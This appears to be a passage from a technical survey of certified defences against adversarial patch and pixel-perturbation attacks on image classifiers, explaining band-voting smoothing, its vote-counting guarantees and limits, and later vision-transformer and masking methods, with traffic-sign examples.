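Voting gives a stronger guarantee when each voter sees a different part of the image and the attacker can alter only a small area. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change pixels as much as they like, but only inside one square patch, such as a sticker. For a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, their system works as follows:

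1. Hide everything except a vertical band 4 pixels wide.
2. Run a network trained on such bands. It votes for every label that scores above a threshold, or abstains if none does.
3. Repeat this for all 32 starting positions, letting the band wrap around the edge of the image.
4. Output the label with the most votes.

A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps bands at 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 starting positions, so it can affect at most 8 of the 32 votes. Each affected vote can move from "stop" to "speed limit 80", which reduces the lead of "stop" by two. A lead above 16 is therefore safe. If "stop" leads by 22 votes to 5, the attacker can at most narrow the result to 14 to 13. If it leads by 21 to 6, the attacker might change the result to 13 to 14. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie, which the system settles by a fixed order of labels.

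A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s, and it cannot overturn a lead of more than twice that many votes. Levine and Feizi found that the same band width worked well for different patch sizes, so one trained network can be used for several sizes.

With 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, the system had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. The best earlier certified method reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with 42-by-42 patches, the system's figures were 13.9% and 44.6%. The CIFAR-10 system needs only 32 runs of the network per image. It counts every vote instead of sampling, so its certificate holds with certainty.

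The guarantee depends on the patch being absent from most voters' inputs, not on diversity, since all 32 votes come from the same network. In N-version perception, every member receives the whole altered image, so the attacker may be able to change all n votes. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so a safe lead would have to exceed 2n, which is impossible with only n votes.

Levine and Feizi's system also loses its guarantee if the attacker can change every pixel slightly, because such a perturbation reaches all the bands. When they tried an L∞ attack of this kind, their system was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

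The count could work for separate sensors if an attacker could reach only some of them. If the attacker controls one of five cameras, a lead of more than two votes is safe, so a four-to-one vote would be enough. But a sticker on the sign may appear in all five pictures.

### Certified budgets in 2025 and 2026

Later systems kept the vote over bands but used better networks. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this significantly improved certified accuracy and reduced computation, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies band voting with vision transformers to ImageNet and the traffic signs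 in GTSRB. It certifies that the correct label stays among the system's top few choices, which is a weaker guarantee for a car because the car has to act on one label.

Other defences hide one region at a time, so that at least one version of the image no longer contains the patch. *CertMask* (2025) takes this approach and tests patches covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image. *MRCert* (2026) uses patches 16 and 32 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, or about 0.5% and 2% of the area. If a road sign 75 cm wide filled the image, a 3% patch would be a sticker about 13 cm wide.

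Band voting has a hard limit on patch size. With 4-pixel bands on a 32-pixel-wide image, a patch 13 pixels wide affects 16 votes, so a guarantee would require a lead above 32 votes, which is impossible. Two separate 5-pixel patches can also affect 16 votes. A better network can't overcome this limit, although narrower bands would raise it slightly.

Small changes to every pixel are harder to certify on large images. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture contains 150,528 values, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 12.2. The largest radius that Horváth and colleagues report for ImageNet is 3.5, at which three networks had a certified accuracy of 18.8%. That radius covers an L∞ budget of only about 2.3/255.

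Adding members can't close this gap. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. Reaching 12.2 would take noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full brightness range, which would hide almost everything in the picture. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.4σ. Horváth and colleagues also cite proofs that, for smoothing in general, guarantees under norms such as L∞ shrink rapidly as images get larger.

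To certify a three-member hard vote that runs once per camera frame, a designer would have to certify at least two members, or every pair, with methods like those Jonas and Evans used. Their experiments used handwritten digits and networks of at most five layers, far smaller than the ResNet-50s in the ImageNet tests.
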